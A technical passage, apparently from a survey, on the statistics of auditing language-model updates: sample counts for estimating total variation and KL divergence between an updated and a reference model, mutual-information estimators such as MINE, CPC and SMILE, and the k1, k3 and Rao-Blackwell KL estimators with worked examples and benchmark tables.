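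Canonne and colleagues also worked out how many samples smaller tolerances require. Let ε₁ be the distance the auditor tolerates, ε₂ the distance the test must detect, and r = ε₁/ε₂². In addition to the samples for the equality test, the auditor needs at least about (k/ln k) × max(r, r²) samples, and k × max(r, r²) are enough. An auditor who accepts a TV of 0.02 and wants to detect 0.1 has r = 2, so the auditor needs between 44,000 and 510,000 extra samples. When the auditor knows Q's probabilities, a tolerance of up to about 0.003 requires no extra samples.

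| Task for one token, k = 128,256 and ε = 0.1 | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Test equality, Q's probabilities known | √k/ε² | 36,000 |
| Test equality from samples of both | k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 55,000 |
| Tell a TV below 0.05 from one above 0.1 | k/(ε² ln k) | 1.1 million |
| Estimate TV, best method | k/(ε² ln k) | 1.1 million |
| Estimate TV from raw frequencies | k/ε² | 12.8 million |

### KL with a limit on the likelihood ratio

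For KL, as the previous section explained, every estimator has infinite worst-case error unless the likelihood ratio P/Q has a known upper bound. Bu and colleagues and Han and colleagues independently proved that if this bound is R, the auditor needs more than about k/ln k samples from P and kR/ln k from Q. For R = 1,000 and the same vocabulary, the auditor needs more than about 11,000 samples from P and 11 million from Q. More samples are needed from Q because a token that contributes to the KL may be 1,000 times rarer under Q than under P. This imbalance suits an auditor who runs the reference model, Q, locally and pays for each answer from the updated model, P.

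With these numbers of samples the error only begins to shrink. If N_P and N_Q are the numbers of samples from the two models, the mean squared error of the best method is about

[k/(N_P ln k) + kR/(N_Q ln k)]² + (ln R)²/N_P + R/N_Q

The squared bracket is the bias, and the remaining terms are random variation. Reducing the error to about 0.1 nats takes roughly ten times as many samples from each model.

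Raw frequencies do worse here too, because they give an infinite KL estimate whenever a token appears in the sample from P but not in the sample from Q. Bu and colleagues avoid this by adding a fraction of a count to every token's total under Q, while Han and colleagues treat each unseen token as if it had appeared once. Both fixes need about ln k times as many samples as the best method. Han and colleagues' best method also works without knowing k or R, but an auditor who doesn't know R can't tell whether the sample was large enough.

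A limit on the ratio helps much less with whole texts, because the ratios of the individual tokens multiply. If the ratio can reach 2 at each token, it can reach 2^500, or about 10^150, over 500 tokens.

### Why whole answers are out of reach

The formulas for a single token also apply to whole answers if k is the number of possible answers. Even if a service samples only from the 20 most likely tokens, there are about 10^13 possible ten-token answers, and the equality test would need about 10 billion samples from each model for ε = 0.1. Each additional token multiplies the number of samples needed by about seven. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) gives a minimum of about 2^(n/2) samples for strings of n binary symbols, which is about 10^75 for 500 symbols.

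Text alone gives no useful upper bound on TV, because a sample without repeats fits identical models and completely different ones equally well. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely answers, where N is enormous. If both models choose among all of them, TV is 0. If P chooses only from a random half and Q only from the other half, TV is 1. In both cases, the auditor sees only a list of different texts until some answer appears twice. By the birthday problem, that takes roughly √N samples.

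### TV as an average over strings

Prefix queries change the situation because they let the auditor work out how probable a particular string is, one token at a time.

Price and colleagues turn such probabilities into an estimate of TV. They start from the definition, TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, and multiply and divide each term by P(y) + Q(y):

TV = Σ [(P(y) + Q(y))/2] × [|P(y) − Q(y)| / (P(y) + Q(y))]

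Here (P(y) + Q(y))/2 is the probability of y when a fair coin flip determines which model generates it. TV is therefore the average of |P − Q|/(P + Q) over strings sampled this way. In the earlier example, P complies with a risky request 50% of the time and Q 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, for compliance, which makes up 30% of the mixed outputs. It is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286, for refusal, which makes up the other 70%. The weighted average is 0.4, which is the TV.

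Each score lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) scores is within ε of the true TV with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating TV to within 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 740 strings, regardless of answer length or vocabulary size. If the auditor draws a new prompt for every string, the same 740 strings estimate the average TV over the prompt distribution to within 0.05.

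With exact probabilities, each string takes about one query per token to each model, so 740 strings of 500 tokens take about 740,000 queries. In general, estimating TV to within ε takes about n/ε² queries for answers of n tokens. Price and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their hard example, the possible answers fall into many blocks, and a hidden coin flip for each block determines whether the two models agree on it or differ completely. Any difference appears only in the last token, after a secret sequence that the auditor has to follow one token at a time, so learning the result of one flip takes about n queries. TV is the share of blocks on which the models differ, and estimating it to within ε takes about 1/ε² flips.

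### When the auditor sees only sampled tokens

Many services return text without probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them. The auditor draws a string from one of the models. At each position in the string, the auditor asks for the next token many times and records how often the model returns the string's own token. The product of these frequencies estimates the string's probability.

The errors accumulate along the string. Let K be the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, for example 20 on a service that samples from the top 20. With r queries at each position, the relative variance of the product is about nK/r. For n = 500 and K = 20, r has to be around 10,000 for the estimate to be even roughly right, which means 5 million queries per string for each model. For a final error of ε, the simplest version of the method needs about 1/ε² strings, with r about nK/ε².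 That is about n²K/ε⁴ queries altogether, or 800 billion for ε = 0.05 and the same n and K.

Price and colleagues reduce this to about n²K/ε², or 2 billion, with multilevel Monte Carlo. The auditor scores many strings roughly, then scores a smaller number at two levels of precision to measure how far off the rough scores are on average. Each further level doubles the queries per position but roughly halves the variance of the correction, so half as many strings are enough. The full bound also includes a factor of ln²(1/ε), about 9 in this example.

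The earlier method of Kumar and colleagues also multiplies estimated next-token probabilities, but it queries each prefix until the required token has appeared a fixed number of times, which could take almost forever for a very rare token. They first mix a little uniform noise into one model's next-token probabilities so that no token is too rare. Their method takes about n³/ε⁵ queries for binary strings, and about V times as many for a vocabulary of V tokens. Price and colleagues don't need the added noise, because in their formula an error in the estimate of P(y) or Q(y) matters only in proportion to P(y) + Q(y), and strings that are unlikely under both models are rarely sampled.

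A server may return probabilities that vary from one query to the next, a case between exact probabilities and sampled tokens. If σ is the relative standard deviation of these probabilities, estimating TV takes about (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries, again apart from the logarithmic factor. This equals the number for exact probabilities when σ = 0. A single sampled token is equivalent to a very noisy report that gives that token probability 1 and all others 0, with σ² just below K. At the 2% noise that Price and colleagues found in some servers, 500-token answers require only a fifth more queries than with exact probabilities, and noise accounts for more than half of the queries only beyond 2,500 tokens. The theorem assumes that the noise averages out over repeated, independent queries. An auditor who doesn't repeat queries will overestimate TV, and may even find a distance between a model and itself.

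The table compares the counts for answers of 500 tokens, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, without constants and logarithmic factors in ε.

| What each query returns | Queries that suffice | Queries that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled token, method of Kumar and colleagues (V = 128,256) | n³V/ε⁵ = 5 × 10^19 | 1.3 million |
| A sampled token, method of Price and colleagues | n²K/ε² = 2 billion | nK/(ε² ln K) = 1.3 million |
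| Probabilities with 2% noise | (n + n²σ²)/ε² = 240,000 | n/ε² = 200,000 |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² = 200,000 | n/ε² = 200,000 |

An auditor who has Q's weights but can only sample tokens from P does not have to query Q repeatedly. The auditor still makes about n²K/ε² queries to P.

### The gap that remains

For sampled tokens, the best method and the best lower bound differ by a factor of about n, up to logarithmic factors. Price and colleagues proved the lower bound by starting with two single-token distributions that are hard to compare and building a model with long answers from each. At each step, a model outputs a draw from its distribution with probability 1/n and a filler token otherwise. On average, only one query in n yields a useful sample, so the bound that Jiao and colleagues proved for single tokens rises by a factor of n.

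Nobody has shown whether the number of sampled tokens needed to estimate TV grows with n or with n². Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, proved that for binary strings, estimating the probability of one string to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes about n²/ε² sampled tokens, and that no method can do better. Current methods for estimating TV depend on this step, so a method whose token count grew only with n would have to estimate TV without first estimating the probabilities of individual strings.

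### What worst-case results leave open for real models

A lower bound shows that some pair of distributions is hard to tell apart, but two particular language models may be much easier. Real models differ in vocabulary, style and content, and an auditor can often use these differences to tell them apart with few samples. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents Anubis, a tool that decides whether most of a collection of code came from a given model. It sorts the samples into groups according to the probability the model gives them, then compares the groups with fresh output from the model. With about 2,000 samples, it separated DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The theorem behind the tool can't explain this result, because it requires a number of samples that grows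 with the square root of the number of possible texts. Anubis succeeded with far fewer because the real models were much easier to tell apart than the worst case.

A test that finds a difference between two models is good evidence that they differ, however few samples it took, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are equal.

Sampling can also require many draws when the difference is real. Price and colleagues tried to measure the distance between vLLM and SGLang from sampled tokens. After 250,000 draws per string, a simple version of their estimator still fell far short of the value they had obtained from probabilities. The typical string contained at least one token with a probability below 0.1%, so the auditor would have needed more than 1,000 draws at each position just to see every token once.

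Short and predictable answers take fewer samples to test. Canonne and colleagues showed that when the auditor knows Q, the number of samples needed depends on how Q spreads its probability, leaving out a small share on the rarest outcomes. If nearly all of the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens, the √k in the formula for an equality test becomes √10, and the number of samples falls from 36,000 to about 320. A similar reduction applies to a prompt that has only a few plausible complete answers.

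Assumptions about a model's structure can help with longer texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test that compares a black-box model with a reference. The black-box model can be anything, but the reference must be described by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numerical weights on the transitions between them. This structure allows the test to reduce the infinite set of strings to a finite one.

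*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) instead assumes that the model under examination has the low-rank structure described in the previous section. An auditor who can query such a model's logits can build a copy within a small TV of the original, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The auditor could then compute the copy's probabilities and compare them with Q's. This guarantee requires the low-rank structure to hold also for texts that the auditor has never tried.

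## Simulations with a known true divergence

Worst-case proofs don't show how an estimator behaves on ordinary data, so researchers also test estimators on artificial data whose true divergence can be calculated from a formula. Real language models are poorly suited to these tests because their true divergence is unknown, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 8 nats from two collections of text is right.

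The usual test draws two lists of d numbers, x and y. Every number has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and each number in x has correlation ρ with its counterpart in y. The mutual information is then −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), which is 10 nats for d = 20 and ρ = 0.795. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the test also works for KL estimators. In the experiments below, P is the distribution of genuine pairs, and Q is the distribution of shuffled pairs, which take x from one pair and y from another. An auditor would replace the genuine and shuffled pairs with texts from the updated and reference models.

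### Learning a likelihood ratio from samples

Most of the estimators train a neural network, called the critic, to give each pair a score T. Each training step draws a batch of genuine and shuffled pairs, computes a formula from their scores, and adjusts the network to increase its value.

MINE uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T]. The logarithm of an average over a small batch is biased, so MINE smooths that average over successive batches during training. The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

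E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)]

This equals the KL divergence when T is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus 1, and is lower for any other critic.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), also known as InfoNCE, works like a multiple-choice test. From a batch of n genuine pairs, the critic gives a positive score f to every combination of an x with a y. CPC then averages

ln [f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / meanⱼ f(xᵢ, yⱼ)]

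The mean includes the genuine partner's score, so it is at least 1/n of the numerator. The estimate therefore cannot exceed ln n, which is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64. Raising this limit by one nat requires a batch 2.7 times as large and about seven times as many scores.

### The variance that remains with a perfect critic

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, asked how well MINE and NWJ would do if training had already found the exact likelihood ratio r = P/Q. The average of r over Q is exactly 1, but both methods estimate it from n samples. Song and Ermon call this average the partition function, and proved that the variance of its estimate is at least

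(e^KL − 1)/n

The variance of r under Q is E_Q[r²] − 1, which equals E_P[r] − 1. By Jensen's inequality, E_P[r] is at least e raised to the average of ln r over P, and that average is the KL divergence.

At 10 nats, e^10 − 1 is about 22,000, so the estimator needs at least 2.2 million samples from Q for a standard error of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). The minimum is about 15,000 samples at 5 nats and about 49 billion at 20 nats. With a batch of 64 at 10 nats, the standard error is at least 18.6, for a quantity whose true value is 1. The variance of the whole NWJ estimate is at least as large at every sample size. Song and Ermon proved the corresponding result for MINE only in the limit of many samples.

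The number of samples needed can be much higher than this minimum. For the correlated Gaussians, E_P[r] equals e^(2KL), so a standard error of 0.1 at a KL of 10 nats requires 49 billion samples.

### Rare outputs that carry most of the average

The same difficulty arises in importance sampling, which estimates an average under P by drawing samples from Q and weighting each one by r. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient if ln r stays close to its mean under P. They proved necessity by estimating the average of the constant 1, which is Song and Ermon's partition function. At 10 nats, this is roughly 22,000 samples. A standard error of 0.1 requires far more because the standard error gives great weight to huge errors that almost never occur, while Chatterjee and Diaconis require only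 that the estimate usually be close.

In one of their examples, Q is 100 tosses of a fair coin and P is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so KL(P‖Q) is 8.2 nats. Outcomes with at least 70 heads contribute 55% of the average of r over Q, but they occur only about once in 25,000 runs of Q. A sample of 10,000 runs has a 68% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate averages about 0.45 instead of the true value of 1.

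The usual check, estimating the variance from the same sample, does little to reveal a bad estimate, because the sample also lacks the rare outcomes that would make the variance large. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimate will probably pass this check, however far apart P and Q are. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples instead, and trusting the estimate only if this average is small, say below 1%. This check also fails if P gives more than half its probability to one output that Q rarely produces and spreads the rest evenly, because all the weights are equal until that output appears.

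*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) analyzes importance sampling, which represents P by N samples from Q with unequal weights. The weights are most unequal when one sample has all the weight, and their KL divergence from equal weights is then ln N. So N samples can't represent a P whose KL divergence from Q is much more than ln N, which matches the ceiling on certified bounds. The paper also shows that accurately estimating the average of r over P takes about E_P[r] samples, if that average is finite. Since E_P[r] is never below e^KL, an auditor should treat e^KL as the minimum sample size.

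### Clipping the large ratios

Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits the variance by clipping e^T in the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ, for a chosen τ. The variance of the clipped average is at most (e^τ − e^(−τ))²/(4n). (The published theorem omits the square.) For τ = 1 and a batch of 64, the standard error of this average is below 0.15.

But clipping large values adds bias. It lowers the second term, which raises the estimate, so SMILE can exceed the true divergence. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, add that SMILE can still be unstable because it doesn't clip the first term.

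Song and Ermon compared the methods on 20-dimensional Gaussians, x and y, with batches of 64. They then replaced each number in y with its cube, which leaves the mutual information unchanged because cubing is reversible. The table gives the results in nats when the true mutual information is 10. The last row shows a different approach, which fits separate probability models (normalizing flows) to x, to y and to the pairs.

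| Estimator | Bias, Gaussian | Standard deviation | Bias, cubed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 5.89 | under 0.1 | 5.99 | 0.1 |
| NWJ | 2.97 | 9.9 | 4.70 | 1.8 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.16 | 0.5 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.22 | 1.2 | 2.81 | 1.0 |
| Flow models | 0.17 | 0.4 | 3.55 | 1.0 |

CPC's estimates are stable but stay at the method's upper limit. SMILE with τ = 1 has almost no bias on the Gaussian data, but cubing one variable lowers its estimate by more than 2 nats. The near-zero bias was partly luck, since the bias was 0.32 on the same Gaussian data when the true value was 6 nats.

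### Checks that need no true value

Song and Ermon also proposed tests for data whose true mutual information is unknown, where X is an image and Y is the same image with its lower rows blacked out. An estimate should be zero when X and Y are independent. It should not change when Y is joined by a copy of itself with more rows blacked out, since the copy adds no information. It should double when X is a pair of independent images and Y is the same pair with lower rows blacked out.

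The tests used handwritten digits and small color photographs. The critic-based methods (CPC, MINE and SMILE) all gave zero for independent data. CPC and SMILE also passed the second test, but MINE failed it on the digits. All three failed the doubling test unless Y contained very few rows. As Y grew, their estimate for two images approached their estimate for one. A method based on generative models (variational autoencoders) gave estimates that almost exactly doubled, but it failed the independence test, and it failed the second test on the photographs. The critic-based methods were therefore unreliable when there was a lot of information to measure, and the generative method was unreliable when there was little.

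An auditor can run the same tests on text. Two batches of answers from the reference model should give an estimate near zero. Cutting every answer to its first 50 tokens shouldn't raise the estimate. Joining independent answers in pairs, P with P and Q with Q, should double the estimate. An estimator that fails a test is unfit for the audit, but one that always returned half the true value would pass all three.

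### Subtracting entropies

McAllester and Stratos estimate large values of mutual information with a difference-of-entropies estimator. Mutual information equals the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known. The estimator fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's. Average log loss involves no exponential, so its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size even when the entropy is large. But because each loss overstates the entropy it estimates, the difference may be too high or too low and is not a guaranteed bound on the mutual information.

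They tested it on 128-dimensional Gaussians, with 3,000 training steps and 128 samples per step. One version used Gaussian models, which match the data, and the other used mismatched logistic distributions.

| True value (nats) | MINE | NWJ | CPC | Entropies, Gaussian | Entropies, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
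| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

Training used 384,000 samples in all, whose natural logarithm is 12.9, so the entropy method gave accurate values far above anything that could be certified from that many samples. It helped that McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which an auditor can't do, and that a logistic distribution is close in shape to a Gaussian. In Song and Ermon's comparison, flow models, which rely on the same kind of subtraction, were off by 3.55 nats on the cubed data.

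McAllester and Stratos also tried the method on real text, using small recurrent language models. It estimated the mutual information at 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits (38 nats) for English–German translations. The true values are unknown, but shuffled pairs have zero mutual information, so the method's estimates for them, −2.4 and −2.6 bits, give some idea of its error.

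For two language models, the corresponding calculation subtracts the entropy of P from Q's average log loss on P's texts. An auditor who has Q's weights needs a fitted model only for the entropy of P, and the result is the lower bound described earlier, apart from sampling error. With text alone, the auditor needs fitted models for both terms, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Which estimators do best now

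Later benchmarks show that tests on Gaussian data overstate how accurate the estimators are. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) built 40 tasks by transforming Gaussian and long-tailed data in ways that preserve mutual information. With 10,000 samples, the critic-based methods were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data, but they became inaccurate at 2 nats when the same data was given a spiral-shaped distortion. Nearly every method failed on long-tailed data, and Czyż and colleagues suspect that much of the information lies in regions that samples rarely reach.

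The tests also included the older KSG estimator, which needs no training and works from the distances between neighboring data points. KSG did well with few dimensions and few samples. But when only two of 25 pairs of coordinates were related, its estimate was about 10% of the true value, while the critic-based methods stayed stable. This second case is closer to an audit, where a change may affect only a few features of a text.

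*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, concludes that no method is best in every case. KSG and a related method did best in low dimensions. Critics worked well on images that another network had first compressed to a short list of numbers. On photographs compressed to 16 numbers, for example, MINE's error was at most 0.02 nats for true values up to 2.3. The critics failed completely on uncompressed photographs.

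MINDE performed best for large values in many dimensions. It uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, and its estimates are not capped at ln N. With 100,000 training samples and a true value of 128 nats, its estimate was about 100 on Gaussian data. The estimate was only 50 when Foresti and colleagues reshaped each coordinate to a uniform distribution, leaving the dependence unchanged. With few samples, MINDE tends to overestimate. It takes lists of real numbers as input, so an auditor would first have to convert texts into embeddings (lists of numbers computed by a neural network), and this conversion may discard the change the auditor is looking for.

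Foresti and colleagues also built a test in which one uninformative symbol dominates and the likelihood ratio varies greatly between outcomes. They found that estimators typically don't learn the highly variable parts of such a distribution, and their estimates are biased. A model that changes its behavior in only a few replies could cause the same problem.

### How far the results carry over to text

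*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) comes closest to a test on text with a known answer. It pairs two different movie reviews that are either both positive or both negative. If the reviews share nothing but this label, their mutual information is exactly 1 bit, and joining ten such pairs gives 10 bits. The critic takes embeddings of the reviews as input.

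At 10 bits (6.9 nats), the mean squared error of the plain Donsker–Varadhan estimator was about 10 million on Gaussian data and 2.3 on text. SMILE with τ = 1 did best on text, at 0.32, while CPC's error was about 18 on both. Much of the advantage on text comes from how Lee and Rhee built the task. Every genuine text pair has the same likelihood ratio, 2^10, so no rare outputs dominate the average and the variance is as low as Song and Ermon's theorem allows. For Gaussians with the same mutual information, the variance is about 1,000 times larger. Lee and Rhee had also fine-tuned the embedding network on the label that the paired reviews share, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown change wouldn't know what to fine-tune on.

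These results matter to any auditor who trains a classifier to tell two models apart, because such a classifier is a critic. If it is trained on equal numbers of texts from P and Q and assigns a text probability c of coming from P, then c/(1 − c) estimates the likelihood ratio. SMILE trains its critic this way. Averaging ln[c/(1 − c)] over new texts from P estimates KL(P‖Q), but poorly when the models are far apart. If the classifier separates its training texts perfectly, further training pushes c closer to 1 for texts from P, and the estimate may be 5 or 50 nats depending on when the auditor stops. The classifier's accuracy on held-out texts is safer to report because it gives a certified lower bound on total variation distance (TV).

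A classifier can miss a real difference, as the critics did on uncompressed photographs. The auditor can also measure this risk by creating a known difference in real text. Suppose a fraction q of the reference model's answers has some property, and the auditor keeps only those. The filtered answers differ from the full set by a KL of exactly ln(1/q) and a TV of 1 − q. For example, keeping the 10% of answers that mention a price gives 2.3 nats and a TV of 0.9, a difference that a classifier should find easily. If half the answers have an even number of words, keeping only those gives about 0.69 nats and a TV of 0.5, but a classifier that works from embeddings may well miss the difference.

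## Measurements using the models' own probabilities

An auditor who can read both models' token probabilities can compute the likelihood ratio of any text directly instead of learning it from samples. To estimate KL(P‖Q), the auditor samples texts from P, scores each one with both models and averages ln(P/Q). This requires no samples from Q, and the log-ratio never has to be exponentiated. The number of texts needed depends on how much the log-ratio varies from text to text, rather than on e^KL as in the previous section.

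### Three estimators

For a text y sampled from P, let r be Q(y)/P(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three quantities that one could average:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the plain Monte Carlo estimator. It is unbiased, which means that its expected value is exactly the KL. Single values can be negative, and so can the average of a small sample, although the KL itself can't. k2 is never negative, but it is biased. k3 is k1 plus r − 1. Over texts from P, r averages 1, because P(y) × Q(y)/P(y) is Q(y), and Q's probabilities sum to 1. The extra term therefore averages zero, and k3 is unbiased too. It is also never negative, since ln r never exceeds r − 1.

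Suppose a token has two possible values, and P gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 while Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL is 0.0204 nats. k1 is −0.182 for the first value and 0.223 for the second, so its standard deviation is 0.20, about ten times the KL. k3 is 0.0177 or 0.0231, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. For a standard error of a tenth of the KL, the auditor needs about 10,000 samples with k1 and two with k3. k2 does nearly as well as k3 here, though its average, 0.0208, is slightly above the KL.

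k1's relative error grows as the models get closer. For similar distributions its variance is about twice the KL, so getting the error down to 10% takes about 200/KL samples. k2 and k3 shrink with the square of the log-ratio, so their standard deviation stays in proportion to the KL. Schulman tested all three on two overlapping normal distributions. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At a KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for the other two, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

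k3 also requires that the texts really come from P. On any other text, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a function that computes k3, the average is still a divergence of some kind but estimates neither KL(P‖Q) nor KL(Q‖P).

### How k3 fails

Fine-tuning often suppresses a behavior, and k3 is unreliable when this happens. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of one of them from 0.1 under Q to one in a million under P. KL(P‖Q) is then about 0.105. When a sample from P contains the rare outcome, r is 100,000 and k3 is almost as large. This rare outcome gives k3 a standard deviation of about 100, nearly 1,000 times the KL.

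| Estimator | Similar models (KL 0.0204): mean | Standard deviation | Suppressed behavior (KL 0.105): mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0204 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| k2 | 0.0208 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| k3 | 0.0204 | 0.003 | 0.105 | 100 |

A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing the rare outcome. If it does, every value of k3 is 0.0054, a twentieth of the true KL, and the error bar is zero because the values are identical. On the same outputs, k1 gives 0.1054, which is almost exactly right. One warning sign is that the average of r is 0.9 when it should be 1, because the sample lacks an outcome that has a tenth of Q's probability. The k3 estimate minus the k1 estimate always equals the average of r minus 1, so an auditor who computes both estimates can check for this by subtracting them.

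If P never produces the outcome, k3 stays at 0.0054 however large the sample. Amini and colleagues note that r averages 1 only if P can produce everything that Q can. A service that samples P from only the 20 most likely tokens does not meet this condition.

They also treat k3 as one of a family of estimators that add α(r − 1) to k1, with α = 1 for k3. The variance is lowest when α = (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)) / Var(r). For the two similar models above, this α is 1.01, so k3 is close to ideal. For the suppressed behavior, it is about 0.0001, so the best estimator in the family is practically k1. Training software usually computes k3 for each token and adds up the results, which keeps the ratios of different tokens from multiplying. However, a single token that is likely under Q but very unlikely under P is enough to cause the same problem.

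In reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty holds a model near its reference, an unbiased estimate of the KL can still have a biased gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating k1 gives zero on average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that some setups with biased gradients made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

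### Exact KL at every token

At each position in a sampled text, both models give a probability for every possible next token, but k1 uses only the probabilities of the token that came up. Amini and colleagues replace that token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | text so far) ln [P(v | text so far) / Q(v | text so far)]

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer one over the positions of a text from P. By the chain rule, the average of this double sum over texts from P is KL(P‖Q). The method is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. In the example with two similar models and a single token, one query gives 0.0204 exactly. For longer texts, the estimate still varies because the next-token distributions in the sum depend on the sampled text. The estimate is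 never negative, and it adds little computation, since the models compute all these probabilities anyway. But the auditor has to be able to read them all. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough only if P never samples outside its own list and Q's probabilities for those tokens are available.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Their reference was a version fine-tuned on IMDB movie reviews. To get an updated model that wrote positive reviews, they sampled four continuations per prompt, used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one in each pair, and trained the reference on these preferences with 5,000 examples. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the updated model.

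| Estimator | Estimated KL (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 continuation per prompt | 10 continuations per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwell | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwell estimator had roughly half the variance of k1, so k1 would need about twice as many texts for the same precision. The choice between k1 and k3 mattered far more. The reference model often wrote negative reviews and the updated model rarely did, as in the example of suppressed behavior above, and k3 had 16 times the standard deviation of k1. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in r, but the average would also be low if the sample missed the rare negative reviews.

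They also stated, as a theorem, that the Rao–Blackwell estimator never has more variance than k1, but this is wrong. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, gives a counterexample, and the following is another. Suppose P starts an answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and Q with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After "Yes", P always stops, while Q stops two-thirds of the time. After "No", both always stop. P then has two possible answers with probability 0.5 each, and Q gives each of them 0.4. k1 is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, for both answers, so it is exact every time. The Rao–Blackwell estimate is 0.426 after "Yes" and 0.020 after "No", with a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging reduces the variance at each token, but in k1 the deviations at different tokens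 can cancel, and here they cancel completely.

Re and colleagues restore the guarantee by combining the two estimates. They move from k1 towards the Rao–Blackwell value by the fraction that minimizes the variance, so the result's variance is never higher than that of either estimate alone. The counterexample seems to matter little in practice. In their tests on KL, entropy and several other losses, the Rao–Blackwell estimator alone had lower variance than plain Monte Carlo in every configuration, and in the best case it matched plain Monte Carlo with 17 times as many samples.

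### Lower bounds and the missing upper bound

Large negative values of k1 are rare whatever P and Q are, although no similar limit applies to large positive values. Since r averages at most 1 over texts from P, Markov's inequality implies that r exceeds e^t with probability at most e^−t. The log-ratio ln(P/Q) therefore falls below −t with probability at most e^−t. For example, it falls below −10 for at most one text in 22,000 from P.

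The limit on the lower tail lets an auditor certify a lower bound on the KL. Before looking at the data, the auditor decides to clip every value to the range from −5 to 20. Lowering the values above 20 can only reduce the average, which is safe for a lower bound. Raising the values below −5 adds at most e^−5, or 0.007 nats, because of that limit. The clipped values span 25 nats, so with 10,000 texts Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.31 nats at 95% confidence. If the clipped values average 6.7 nats, about the difference in the movie-review experiment, the auditor can certify a KL of at least 6.38 nats.

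Nothing similar limits the log-ratio from above. The earlier argument against certified upper bounds therefore still applies, because knowing both models' probabilities for every reply in the sample doesn't help with a reply that isn't there. The Rao–Blackwell estimator does slightly better, because it includes the first token of a rare passage even when P goes on to write something else. But suppose that P writes a certain 500-token passage in one reply in 10,000, and that each token is on average e^10 times as likely under P as under Q. The passage adds 0.5 nats to the KL, of which its first token contributes only 0.001 nats. The estimator misses the contribution of the other 499 tokens unless the passage appears in the sample. An upper bound can be certified only if there is a known limit on each token's likelihood ratio, which an auditor can sometimes compute from the weights.

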